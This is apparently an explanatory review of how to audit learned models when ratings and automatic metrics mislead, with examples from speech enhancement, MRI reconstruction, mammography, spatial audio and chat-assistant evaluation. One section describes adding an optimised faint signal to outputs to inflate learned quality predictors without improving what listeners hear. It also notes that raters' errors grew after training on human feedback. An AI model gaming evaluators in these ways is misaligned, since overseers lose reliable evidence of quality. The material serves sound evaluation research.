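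Sach and colleagues recommend that researchers report phone similarity, which compares speech sounds in the output with those in the clean recording, alongside ratings and reference-free scores. But in Japanese, phone similarity rose from 0.36 for the noisy input to 0.44 for T13, while character accuracy fell by half. The two metrics use different recognisers, and phone similarity covers only the clips that have a clean recording, which may explain the conflict. An auditor who checked only whether phone similarity had improved on the input would have passed the Japanese output. Comparing T13 with the other enhancers would have revealed the problem, since 0.44 was the lowest Japanese score of the 13.

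### Low scores for harmless differences

A disagreement between raters and a metric can also come from an error in the metric. Voran (2021), in *Full-Reference and No-Reference Objective Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Speech*, measured both the size and sign of such errors. The data were 256 speech files, each rated by 100 listeners on a scale from 0 to 100. The files covered 14 neural codecs, which compress speech and regenerate it with a neural network, and 18 conventional conditions, including original speech.

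Metrics and ratings use different units, so Voran first fitted a curve to convert each metric's output to the listeners' scale. The fit used only the conventional conditions. On the neural codecs, all eight reference-based metrics then underestimated the listeners' ratings, by 20 to 31 points on average, and all five reference-free metrics overestimated them, by 17 to 27 points.

Part of the underrating came from jitter, small, continually changing timing shifts that listeners apparently did not mind. Voran changed one reference-based metric, ViSQOL, so that it matched each moment of the clean recording to the best-fitting moment nearby in the output. Its scores for four neural conditions rose by 7 to 31 points, while its score for a conventional codec of similar quality did not change. Mismatches in loudness from syllable to syllable accounted for some of the remaining error.

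Averaging one metric of each kind almost eliminated the mean error. This helps predict ratings but is risky in an audit, because the errors cancel only while they have opposite signs and similar sizes. The average would also have obscured the contrast that made T13 stand out.

Reference-based metrics can also miss differences that people hear. Jepsen and Jensen found almost no correlation (0.05) between the difference in two recordings' PESQ scores and how often listeners could tell the recordings apart. For SCOREQ, a newer reference-free predictor, the correlation was 0.59. The blog post *A Curious Case of the Missing Measure* reports a similar failure for 150 short sounds reconstructed by two audio models. Three common distance measures were no better than chance at identifying which reconstructions people could tell from the originals. That test had only three listeners, two of whom co-wrote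 the post.

### Failures of learned quality predictors

Reference-free predictors are trained on human ratings, so they also learn to give little weight to errors that raters miss. If listeners gave high scores to natural-sounding speech with wrong words, a predictor that penalized wrong words would match their ratings less well.

*Are These Even Words?* tests an extreme case in which a speech model produces fluent gibberish that is not based on any text. The researchers scored the gibberish with several predictors, and two leading ones, UTMOSv2 and Distill-MOS, could not distinguish it from real talks. In a second test, ten people transcribed speech that other models had generated from silent videos of moving lips. Distill-MOS scores had a correlation of only 0.01 with the transcribers' word error rate.

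A simple alternative did better. The researchers ran a small speech recogniser on each clip and used a language model to measure how improbable the resulting text was. This improbability correlated at 0.59 with the word error rate, and measuring it requires neither a clean recording nor a transcript. But it only measures whether the words make sense together, so it misses the error if an enhancer turns "Tuesday" into "Thursday" and the sentence remains just as probable.

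Predictors also fail when someone optimises for them. In *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026) added a faint signal to the output clips of seven enhancers from the next URGENT challenge, without changing the enhancers. They adjusted this signal in 500 small steps, each of which raised the average score from four predictors while limiting the change to the clip.

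All four scores rose for all seven enhancers. At the stronger of two settings, the NISQA score of the organisers' baseline rose from 2.98 to 5.04, above the top of the five-point scale NISQA is supposed to predict. Distill-MOS, which the researchers had left out of the optimisation, changed by at most 0.03 for any enhancer. The reference-based metrics stayed about the same or got slightly worse.

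Eleven listeners then compared original and altered versions of ten clips in a MUSHRA test. On the 100-point scale, the altered versions scored 0.2 to 1.2 points lower. None of these differences was significant, so Ochiai and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which put the largest plausible change at 4.3 points in either direction. The same listeners rated two of the original enhancers 8.5 points apart, so the test could detect a real difference. The test covered only two enhancers and ten English clips, but the large gains in predicted quality did not appear in the ratings.

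This matters because predictors can determine which systems people hear. *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the new rules, under which metrics select six entries and listeners then rank them. On the public leaderboard, the added signal would have moved the baseline from thirteenth place to sixth, enough to qualify. Listeners rate only quality, so content errors count only in the first stage. An entry with T13's ranks would probably have been eliminated at that stage, but one that hallucinated less often might have qualified.

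Using several predictors gives some protection against optimisation for any one of them. When Ochiai and colleagues optimised for DNSMOS alone, the other three predictors' scores stayed level or fell, and the baseline did not rise in the ranking. Because a system could still be optimised for all the predictors at once, the researchers recommend that organisers keep the ones used for ranking secret. Auditors should take the same precaution with ordinary enhancers, because some developers train their models to raise predicted scores and a predictor not used in training provides better evidence.

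### Speech recognisers as metrics

Character and word accuracy depend on the recogniser that produces the transcript. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) examines which recognisers behave most like people. Twenty people transcribed English recordings in moderate noise, before and after processing by five enhancers, and seven recognisers transcribed the same audio. The table shows the results for two of the recognisers, together with the SCOREQ quality predictions.

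| Audio | Word accuracy, people | Word accuracy, Parakeet | Word accuracy, QuartzNet | SCOREQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.1% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 4.59 |
| Noisy | 85.6% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 1.91 |
| NCSN++M | 81.2% | 89.8% | 71.2% | 2.80 |
| SE-Mamba | 77.7% | 87.2% | 72.7% | 3.07 |
| StoRM | 76.7% | 85.6% | 66.2% | 3.17 |
| SB-SGMSE+ | 76.1% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 3.04 |
| SGMSE+ | 69.0% | 73.4% | 59.7% | 3.46 |

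All five enhancers made the speech harder for people to transcribe. SGMSE+, a generative model, received the highest predicted quality, but people transcribed the fewest words correctly from its output. T13 showed the same pattern, but here the evidence comes from human transcripts.

QuartzNet, a small recogniser that copes badly with noise, gave the opposite result. Its accuracy rose with every enhancer, so an auditor who relied on it would have reported that all five made speech easier to understand. Parakeet, a much larger model trained on a great deal of speech, ranked the seven conditions in the same order as people did, but made only about a third as many errors as they did on the noisy recordings. Strong recognisers use context to fill in words that are unclear from the sound alone, which hides some of the damage an auditor wants to measure. Parakeet is therefore useful for finding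 which enhancer loses more words, but not for estimating how many words a listener will lose.

A recogniser that makes little use of context can be better for detecting whether an enhancer has damaged individual sounds. In *Are These Even Words?*, the method that scores a transcript's probability worked better with QuartzNet than with Parakeet, apparently because Parakeet turned damaged speech into sensible sentences.

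Recognisers also hallucinate. Whisper, a widely used family of models, sometimes repeated the same words over and over, and because inserted words count as errors, one clip received a word accuracy of −2061%. Such outliers can badly distort an average. For one version of Whisper, the correlation with human results across conditions rose from 0.50 to 0.99 when de Oliveira and colleagues set all negative accuracies to zero. An auditor should inspect these clips before attributing the errors to the enhancer.

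Enhancement can reduce word errors, and generative models do not always hallucinate. Shetu, Habets and Brendel (2026), in *A Comparison of Generative and Discriminative Methods for Speech Enhancement*, trained a range of models on about 1,000 hours of speech in heavy noise and measured word errors with a small version of Whisper. Where the noise was 4 to 7 dB louder than the speech, the word error rate was 89% on the noisy input and between 39% and 62% after enhancement by six generative models. De Oliveira and colleagues used recordings that were mostly much less noisy, and people could already understand most of the words, which left less room for improvement. When the noise was more than about 7 dB louder than the speech, however, word accuracy dropped sharply and the outputs contained sounds absent from the clean recordings.

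### How closely a metric can match noisy ratings

Some disagreement between metrics and ratings comes from noise in the ratings. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) calculates how much to expect. It considers how well a perfect metric, one that outputs the true quality of every clip, would agree with the mean opinion scores from a real test.

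Suppose that n people rate each clip, that their ratings average out to its true quality in the long run, and that single ratings of a clip have an average variance of v. The mean opinion score then differs from the true quality by a random error with variance v/n. Even the perfect metric will therefore have a typical (root-mean-square) error of √(v/n) against the scores. This error also adds to the spread of the scores, so the highest correlation that any metric can expect is

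maximum correlation = √[T / (T + v/n)]

where T is the variance of true quality across clips. A metric can beat this figure by luck on one test, or by memorising ratings from its training data, but not consistently on new data.

In 18 tests of speech, images and video, with more than 493,000 ratings in total, Pieper and Voran found an average v of 0.64. The maximum correlations ranged from 0.86, in a test with about 3.5 ratings per clip, to 0.99. All the tests covered the whole quality scale. The formula gives much lower maximum correlations when the clips are similar in quality, as they tend to be when the best systems are compared. The table assumes v = 0.64 throughout.

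| Ratings per clip | Smallest typical error | Maximum correlation, wide range of quality (T = 0.8) | Maximum correlation, narrow range (T = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 24 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

With eight ratings per clip, a gap of 0.3 points between a metric and a single clip's score is not evidence of a hidden error. To suspect one, an auditor needs a larger gap, or a gap in the same direction across many clips.

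Noise may also explain part of a gap in results from *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026*. The best predictor of absolute ratings reached a rank correlation of 0.779, but the best predictor of comparisons between two enhanced versions of the same clip reached only 0.487. When listeners heard a larger difference between the two versions, predictors were more likely to pick the one listeners preferred. Pieper and Voran's limits apply to ordinary correlation, not rank correlation, so they do not show exactly how much predictors could still improve.

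The derivation assumes that ratings average out to the true quality. When all raters share an error, the formula describes agreement with the wrong value. If a predictor gave T13's Chinese clips exactly the scores a very large panel would, it would match the ratings as closely as any metric can, even though a recogniser could recover only a fifth of the characters.

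## Giving raters a task with a known answer

Raters can expose errors they do not notice if an auditor gives them a task with a correct answer instead of asking how good an output is. For example, an auditor can ask a radiologist to find a tumour in a scan. Missing the tumour can reveal a problem with the scan even if the radiologist thinks it looks excellent.

The auditor picks a task that people will use the model's output for, collects cases with known answers, and records how often people are wrong and in which direction when they use that output. The same or similar people also do the task with the original or with the output of an established method. People miss some tumours even in a perfect scan, so the auditor attributes only the difference between the two results to the model.

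| Output | Task | Source of the correct answer | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical image | Mark every lesion | Biopsy, later scans or an artificial lesion | Missed lesions or false alarms |
| Spatial sound | Point to the source | The direction that the experimenter chose | Response angle minus true angle |
| Enhanced speech | Write down the words | The script that the speaker read | Lost, added or exchanged words |

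### How reconstruction can erase or invent a detail

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner does not record a picture directly. It takes many measurements, each of the strength of one pattern of stripes across the body, and a program computes the image from them. A complete set takes a long time to collect, so fast scans skip many of the measurements. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, write the process as

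y = Ax + n

where x is the image, A describes how the scanner measures it, n is noise and y is the resulting data. If the scanner skips too many measurements, many different images fit the same data. The program has to choose among them with a prior, an assumption about what such images usually look like. A learned reconstructor gets its prior from the scans it was trained on.

In a simple example, an image has two pixels and the scan measures only their sum. The true values are 9 and 1, because the first pixel contains a bright lesion, so the scan measures 10. If neighbouring pixels were nearly always equal in the training scans, the model will output 5 and 5, which removes the lesion but still sums to 10. A model with a different prior could make the opposite mistake and turn a true 5 and 5 into 9 and 1, which would look like a lesion. The null space of A is the set of changes that leave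 every measurement the same, such as adding 4 to one pixel and subtracting 4 from the other.

Developers often check a reconstruction by computing the measurements it would have produced and comparing them with the real ones. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check cannot detect changes in the null space, the part of the image that does not affect the measurements, which grows as the scan skips more data. Uncertainty maps are not a reliable substitute, because a model can assign low uncertainty to the place where it removed a lesion.

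### The fastMRI challenges

Two competitions run by New York University and Facebook provided early examples of lost and invented details. *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2019 round, in which teams reconstructed knee scans from about a quarter or an eighth of the measurements. The organisers had the full data for every scan, so they had a reference for every output. They chose finalists by structural similarity (SSIM), a metric that compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches and equals 1 for identical images. Seven radiologists then ranked the finalists by overall image quality.

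In one knee, the full scan showed a small bony growth that was not visible in any of the four best reconstructions from a quarter of the data. These four entries each had an average SSIM of about 0.93. In another knee, the four best reconstructions at the higher speed failed to show a torn meniscus. Knoll and colleagues note that any method, learned or not, might have lost such faint details with so little data. They also acknowledge that the radiologists judged subjective quality, not whether they would reach the same diagnosis.

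For the 2020 round, which used brain scans, the organisers instead asked six radiologists to rank the finalists by how well they depicted the disease, with the full scan available for comparison (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020, *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*). In 16 of 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also received the best average rank, so SSIM usually predicted which entry the radiologists preferred.

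SSIM was a poor guide to hallucination. Some images with high SSIM contained a false blood vessel, a false fold in the brain's surface, or a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. In other cases a model had turned an abnormality into something resembling normal anatomy. The radiologists could recognise these errors because they had the full scan, which a doctor using a fast scanner would not have. A ranking also doesn't show how many tumours or strokes a doctor would have missed.

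### Why a whole-image average hides a small error

Besides SSIM, researchers often report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 log₁₀(peak²/MSE) decibels, where "peak" is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error over the whole image. Suppose that a lesion fills a fraction f of the volume, and that the mean squared error inside it is r times the error B in the rest of the image. Then

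MSE = f × rB + (1 − f) × B = B × [1 + f(r − 1)]

If the lesion is reconstructed as well as everything else, r is 1 and the MSE is simply B. Erasing the lesion raises r and therefore lowers the PSNR by

10 log₁₀[1 + f(r − 1)]

Mai and colleagues apply this formula to a stroke of 100 mm³, about 6 mm across, which a standard scan can just resolve. In a brain of 1.4 litres, f is about 0.00007. Even if the squared error inside the stroke is 100 times the error elsewhere, the PSNR falls by only 0.03 decibels.

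| Erased lesion | Volume | Fall in PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny bleed | 5 mm³ | 0.0015 dB |
| Small stroke | 100 mm³ | 0.03 dB |
| Larger stroke | 500 mm³ | 0.15 dB |

If a new model erased the 100 mm³ stroke but reduced the squared error in the rest of the brain by 1%, its PSNR would still go up. This calculation assumes that the error is uniform outside the lesion. It estimates how much erasing a stroke changes PSNR, but does not estimate how often real models erase strokes.

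Few studies of image reconstruction combine fidelity metrics with assessments by human readers. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and its evaluation. Only 18 (6.8%) recorded both a fidelity metric and an assessment by readers on the same data. None reported a rank correlation between a fidelity metric and radiologists' diagnostic assessments of learned brain reconstructions. Among studies of generative models, 39% mentioned hallucination or unstable output, but only 11% used readers. These figures are lower bounds, because Mai and colleagues classified the studies mainly from titles, abstracts and keywords.

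### Model observers and inserted lesions

Reader studies take up a lot of radiologists' time. A model observer is a mathematical substitute that performs the same detection task on thousands of images. The Hotelling observer, a standard version, requires two things: the average difference Δ between images with and without a particular lesion, and the covariance matrix K, which describes how pixel values vary together from image to image. It gives each pixel a weight, K⁻¹Δ, and adds up the weighted pixel values. A high total means that the lesion is probably present. The observer's sensitivity is

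d′ = √(Δᵀ K⁻¹ Δ)

This is the same d′ that describes a human rater, so Φ(d′/√2) again gives the proportion correct when the observer has to choose between an image with the lesion and one without it.

In the simplest case, the lesion changes each of m pixels by c, and the noise is independent across pixels with standard deviation σ. The formula then reduces to d′ = c√m/σ. In the following invented example, the lesion covers 20 pixels and its true contrast is 2.

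| | Conventional image | Learned reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ | 5 | 2.5 |
| Contrast of the lesion, c | 2 | 0.8 |
| Mean squared error outside the lesion | 25 | 6.25 |
| Mean squared error inside the lesion | 25 | 7.7 |
| d′ | 1.79 | 1.43 |
| Correct choices between two images | 90% | 84% |

The learned reconstruction has half the noise and would probably look much better, but the lesion is harder to detect because the model reduced the lesion's contrast by more than it reduced the noise. Squared error is lower everywhere, even inside the lesion, so measuring it there separately would not reveal the problem.

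Real noise is correlated between pixels, so the full matrix K is necessary. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, K has more than four billion entries. The channelised Hotelling observer makes K smaller by first reducing each image to the outputs of a few filters, often chosen to imitate human vision. With ten filters, K has only 100 entries.

Researchers have used model observers for decades, for example to choose radiation doses in other kinds of imaging. Mai and colleagues found none in the 263 studies they reviewed, but their search terms did not include the names of model observers, so they may have missed some. They suggest that researchers have avoided the method because it requires an exactly specified lesion and a statistical description of the background, which are both hard to provide when a learned prior fills in part of the image.

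An auditor can specify the lesion by inserting an artificial one. They take the raw measurements from a healthy person's scan, calculate what a chosen lesion would have added to them, and run the reconstructor with and without that addition. The difference between the two outputs is the part of the lesion that the reconstructor preserved. If the inserted lesion is 10 units brighter than its surroundings and the outputs differ by 6 units at that location, the reconstructor has removed 40% of the contrast. Pasting the lesion into the finished image would not test the reconstructor, because it would not have processed the lesion.

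A learned model may preserve a bright lesion and erase a faint one, so the auditor has to repeat the test with lesions of many sizes, contrasts and positions. Radiologists or a model observer can then search a random mixture of scans with and without lesions. Inserted lesions would also help where real cases are scarce. Mai and colleagues found that none of the datasets named in their studies covered acute stroke or bleeding in the brain. But artificial lesions have only the features that someone programmed, so the auditor also needs some real lesions.

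### Image quality and detection in reader studies

Images that look better, or just as good, do not always help radiologists find more. *Generating synthetic CEM from low-energy images using deep learning* (Zormpas-Petridis, Kalantar and colleagues, 2026) tested a model for contrast-enhanced mammography. Normally, the patient is injected with iodine, and the scanner combines low- and high-energy X-ray images into one that highlights tissue where iodine has collected. The model generates this combined image from the low-energy image alone. This is image synthesis rather than reconstruction, but both require the model to supply information it was not given.

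Radiologists judged that the synthetic images closely resembled the real ones, and they reported no invented structures. Three radiologists then looked for lesions in 63 breasts without knowing the diagnoses. The correct answers came from biopsies or at least a year of follow-up. The table combines the three radiologists' results.

| | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions found, out of 111 | 97 (87%) | 80 (72%) |
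| False alarms, out of 78 | 6 (8%) | 8 (10%) |
| d′ | 2.6 | 1.9 |

The number of misses rose from 14 to 31, while the number of false alarms hardly changed. The fall in d′ means that the lesions were harder to tell from healthy tissue, so greater reluctance to report lesions cannot alone explain the extra misses. The synthetic images systematically showed lesions slightly too dark and fatty tissue slightly too bright. When the researchers placed the real and synthetic images side by side, they could see the missed lesions in both. Raters comparing the synthetic images with the real ones might therefore have accepted images in which radiologists searching for lesions missed them.

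All three radiologists found fewer lesions in the synthetic images, but the test had only 40 patients from one hospital, and the paper gives no significance test for the drop. The radiologists did not rate image quality on a scale, so the study does not show that they can rate images highly and still detect lesions less well in them.

Mai and colleagues compared quality and diagnosis more directly by having two neuroradiologists read 66 pairs of brain examinations. Each pair had a ten-minute examination and a two-minute one reconstructed with the help of machine learning. The readers rated overall diagnostic quality the same for both and agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 pairs. In the remaining pair, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see in the fast examination. That examination also used thicker slices in a slightly different position, so the reconstruction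 may not have caused the difference.

In another study, image quality improved but radiologists' accuracy did not change. *Deep learning-based combined noise reduction and contrast enhancement for post-neoadjuvant pancreatic cancer* (Hong, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that reduces noise and increases contrast in computed tomography (CT) scans. In scans of 114 patients who had received chemotherapy for pancreatic cancer, the program more than doubled the median contrast-to-noise ratio between the tumour and the surrounding pancreas. Radiologists scored the processed images higher on most aspects of quality, though they thought the images looked more artificial. When the radiologists predicted whether surgeons would be able to remove the whole tumour, their accuracy was between 62% and 66% with either kind of image.

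The task was too hard for this result to show that the program is safe. After chemotherapy, scar tissue looks much like living tumour on a scan. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, was between 0.49 and 0.52 for every reader and both kinds of image. Surgeons had removed the whole tumour in 68% of the patients, so someone who predicted success for everybody would have been right more often than any of the three radiologists. Accuracy can hardly fall when people are already guessing, so an auditor has to choose a task that people can do with good images. The program's maker funded the study, but the researchers controlled the data.

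Quality and detection can also improve together. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) compared two learned reconstructions of the same scans from 47 patients with 117 brain metastases in total. All three readers gave the newer method better scores for overall quality. They also marked suspected metastases and rated their confidence. A combined measure of their performance, comparable to the AUC, rose from 0.797 to 0.842 with the newer method (p = 0.042).

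Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, which fell from 332 to 244 across the three readers. The readers found only slightly more metastases, 280 out of 351 compared with 273, and no reader's sensitivity changed significantly. Both methods were learned, so the study gives no information about lesions that both of them erased. Two other doctors had established the correct answers using other types of scan and scans from other dates, which could have revealed some of those lesions but not necessarily all.

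### Pointing to a sound

A program can filter a sound so that it seems to come from a particular direction when played over headphones. A head-related transfer function (HRTF) describes how a person's head, torso and outer ears change a sound from each direction before it reaches the ear canal. Differences in timing and loudness between the two ears indicate how far to the left or right a sound is. Listeners tell front from back and high from low using peaks and dips in the spectrum caused by the folds of the outer ear, which differ from person to person. Measuring someone's HRTF requires a special room and equipment, so researchers try to calculate it from scans or photographs.

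A listener who hears a voice behind them cannot know that it should have been in front, and may find it realistic. In a localisation test, the experimenter chooses the direction and the listener points to where the sound seems to be. Researchers measure the signed error separately for the lateral angle (left to right) and the polar angle, which runs from the front (0°) over the head (90°) to the back (180°).

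Researchers report the absolute error and the share of front–back confusions as well as the average signed error, because positive and negative errors can cancel out. Suppose half the sounds come from directly in front and half from directly behind. A listener who confuses front and back every time has errors of +180° and −180°, which average to zero. A listener who hears everything behind has errors of +180° and 0°, which average to +90°.

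*Evaluation of Head-Related Transfer Functions Across Five Levels of Individualisation* (Pirard and Poole, 2026) tested five kinds of head-related transfer function (HRTF) on 19 listeners, who wore virtual reality headsets and pointed to short bursts of noise from 33 directions. Some of the data came from a 27-listener experiment that *Photogrammetry-Reconstructed 3D Head Meshes for Accessible Individual Head-Related Transfer Functions* (Pirard, Picinali and Poole, 2026) describes in full, so the two papers' results are not independent. None of the HRTFs came from a learned model, but the test would work the same way for one that did.

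| HRTF | Spectral distance from the listener's own | Absolute polar error | Front–back confusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener's own, measured | 0 | 30.1° | 8.1% |
| Listener's own, from a detailed 3D scan | 9.0 dB | 35.6° | 10.1% |
| Another person's, measured | 6.6 dB | 41.8° | 9.1% |
| Dummy head, measured | 7.6 dB | 48.8° | 17.2% |
| Listener's own, from photographs | 10.2 dB | 51.4° | 18.2% |

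The errors in the last row come from the 27-listener experiment, and those in the other rows come from the 19 listeners. The spectral distances are medians for 150 people.

The dummy head's HRTF, a common substitute for individual measurements, shifted responses towards the rear compared with the listener's own HRTF. The HRTF from photographs, which had lost the fine shape of the ear, was worse than a randomly chosen stranger's. The 27 listeners' responses with it barely correlated (0.03) with the true polar angle of sounds directly in front, above or behind, compared with 0.55 for their own measured HRTF. Left–right errors did not differ significantly between the five HRTFs, so a test of lateral angle alone would have missed these differences.

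The test was also fairly repeatable. Listeners took it twice with their own measured HRTF, typically about a year apart, and their average errors did not change significantly. Pirard and Poole had excluded a twentieth listener whose two sets of results were inconsistent.

The spectral distance in the table is the root-mean-square difference in decibels between two HRTFs, averaged over all directions and both ears. Pirard and colleagues tested whether it predicted how much accuracy each of the 27 listeners lost with a stranger's HRTF. For four measures of localisation, the correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.23, and none was significant. With so few listeners, the 95% confidence interval for the highest correlation runs from about −0.16 to 0.56, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The distances also covered a narrow range, from 5.3 to 8.8 dB.

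The table gives another reason to doubt the metric. The HRTFs from detailed scans scored worse on spectral distance than the dummy head's, yet listeners located sounds significantly better with them. Much of the distance comes from frequencies above 12 kilohertz, where the simulation is less accurate and the measuring microphones also affect the result. Listeners rely more on some parts of the spectrum than on others, so an average that weights all frequencies equally can be dominated by differences that hardly affect localisation.

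### Writing down words and checking them against the input

For speech, the simplest task is transcription. De Oliveira and colleagues used it to show that five speech enhancers made words harder to recognise. Transcription works best when listeners cannot guess missed words from context, so testers can use grammatical sentences without a sensible meaning, such as "The green clock sold a quiet river".

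A rhyme test is better than transcripts of ordinary sentences for finding the direction of an error. The listener hears one word and chooses between two that differ in a single consonant, such as "veal" and "feel". If listeners often choose "feel" when the speaker said "veal" but rarely make the opposite mistake, the enhancer is probably removing the sound of the vocal cords vibrating, which distinguishes "v" from "f". Transcripts contain the same information, but the auditor needs many more of them to find the pattern.

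Both tests require a script, which recordings from real streets and offices don't have. Listeners can instead check the output against the noisy input, as they did in the test for *AuraSE*. The paper's enhancer scored highest of the systems tested, but readers can't tell from the overall score how many words changed.

The enhancer's design could also lead listeners to share its mistakes. It receives a transcript that a speech recogniser has made from the noisy input. If the recogniser gets a word wrong, the enhancer may produce the wrong word clearly, and a listener who then plays the noisy original may hear the word they now expect. To reduce this risk, an auditor could have listeners write down what they can make out in the noisy clip before they hear the enhanced one.

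The auditor can also measure how well listeners perform this check by including clips with known answers. For example, a speaker records a sentence once with "fifteen" and once with "fifty". The auditor adds noise to one recording and plays it with a clean copy of either recording, and the listener says whether the words match. The hits and false alarms give d′ for each noise level. Where d′ is close to zero, listeners cannot tell whether the words match, so their approval of real clips with that much noise is no evidence that the enhancer preserved the words.

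## Using a small set of trusted labels

Thorough checks are slow, so an auditor can rarely check every output. But the auditor can check a random sample to estimate how far off the ratings are on average, then use that estimate to correct the average rating of all the outputs.

### Correcting the average rating

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have many machine predictions and few careful measurements. It works the same way for cheap ratings and trusted labels. For a simple average, survey statisticians call it the difference estimator.

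Let f be a rater's verdict on an output (1 for approved, 0 for rejected) and Y the trusted label (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Then

corrected rate = mean of f over all N outputs + mean of (Y − f) over the n checked outputs

Suppose that raters approve 80% of 10,000 answers from a chat assistant, and experts then check a random 200 of them:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by raters | 132 | 28 |
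| Rejected by raters | 4 | 36 |

The raters wrongly accepted 14% of the sample and wrongly rejected 2%. The correction is (4 − 28)/200, or −12 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 68%. The table also shows that the raters accepted 28 of the 64 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 44%.

The 95% interval is

corrected rate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (Y − f)/n + variance of f/N)

Here the two variances are 0.146 and 0.16, which gives an interval of ±5.3 points, or about 63% to 73%. The 200 trusted labels alone would also give an estimate of 68%, but with an interval of ±6.5 points. The auditor would need about 290 trusted labels to match the narrower interval without the ratings. Collecting even a million ratings would narrow the interval by less than 0.1 points.

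The checked outputs have to be a random sample. If the experts check only answers that users complained about, they will overestimate the error rate and the correction will be too large. The experts should also not know what the raters decided.

### Why the gain shrinks when raters err often

The width of the interval depends mainly on how much Y − f varies from one output to the next. If raters guessed every age exactly two years too high, Y − f would always be the same, and a few labels would be enough to correct the error. Unpredictable errors make the correction uncertain. In every row of the table below, 68% of answers are right, and the auditor has 200 labels and 10,000 ratings.

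| Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Labels alone | Plain correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | ±6.5 | ±3.5 | ±3.4 |
| 14% | 2% | ±6.5 | ±5.3 | ±5.1 |
| 20% | 8% | ±6.5 | ±7.2 | ±6.2 |

In the last row, the plain correction is worse than ignoring the ratings. The tuned version in *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the ratings less weight when they are poor. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that when ratings far outnumber labels, the share of labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the two. The correlation is 0.62 in the second row and 0.30 in the third, so the ratings save about 39% and 9% of the labels.

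Gao and colleagues tested the method on translations that all had human scores, so they knew the true difference between any two translation systems. They hid most of the human scores and used automatic scores as the ratings to be corrected. With one language model as the scorer, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, while the corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. With few labels, the usual significance test can report differences too often, so a permutation test is safer. Comparing two systems on different inputs increased the variance by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset, so an auditor should check both systems on the same inputs.

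A correction for one model does not carry over to another, even if the raters are equally careful with both. The raters in the example accept 97% of right answers and 44% of wrong ones. If a better assistant is right 90% of the time, they will approve about 92% of its answers, which is less than two points too high. Subtracting the first assistant's 12-point correction would make the estimate about 10 points too low. The ratings also understate the gap between the two assistants, showing 12 points instead of 22.

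An auditor can allow for this by using the raters' error rates directly:

true rate = (approved share − a)/(s − a)

where s is the share of right outputs that raters accept and a is the share of wrong outputs that they accept. When s and a are close, the division magnifies every uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which analyses this correction for automatic judges, finds that a judge near chance level requires far more trusted labels. The error rates can also change from model to model, and they rose after training on human feedback in experiments with the QuALITY reading questions and the APPS programming tasks. Each new model therefore needs its own checked sample.

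### Rare errors

If experts check 200 outputs and find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1.5%. If the error rate is q, the probability of finding no errors in k checks is (1 − q)^k. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, shows that this probability falls to 5% when q reaches 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is close to 3/k. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" for medical statistics in 1983. To show that fewer than one output in a thousand is wrong, an auditor must check about 3,000 outputs and find no errors. The rule assumes that the experts recognise every error they check. If they recognise only half, the error rate could be as high as about 3% even after they check 200 outputs and find no errors.

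Stratified sampling helps the auditor find rare errors. The auditor divides the outputs into groups (strata), checks a random sample from each, and weights each group's error rate by the group's size. Suppose that a speech recogniser gives unusually poor results for 500 of 10,000 enhanced clips. A simple random sample of 200 would include only about ten of these clips. The auditor instead checks 100 of the 500 suspicious clips and 100 of the other 9,500. If 30 of the first hundred and none of the second are wrong, then

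error rate = 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0% = 1.5%

or about 150 clips. The auditor now has 30 examples of the error to study, but does not have a precise total. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the 9,500 unsuspicious clips could be wrong, which is another 285 clips. To estimate the total more precisely, the auditor would have to check more of the clips that look fine.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared ways of choosing which outputs to label, using three sets of preference judgements and 19 question-answering systems. They recommend grouping outputs by an automatic score and, as a starting point, labelling the same proportion of each group. With ten groups, adding a correction like the one above reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% in the main tests, because grouping had already used most of the information in the scores. Labelling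 a larger share of some groups sometimes helped more, but it made the results worse when the automatic scores were confident and human judgements varied, because those groups received too few labels.

### Seeded errors

An auditor can also insert known faults into some outputs to estimate how many errors raters miss. The raters review the outputs as usual, without knowing which contain these seeded faults, and the auditor counts how many they catch. If raters catch a share c of the seeded faults and find F natural ones, the estimated total number of natural faults is F/c.

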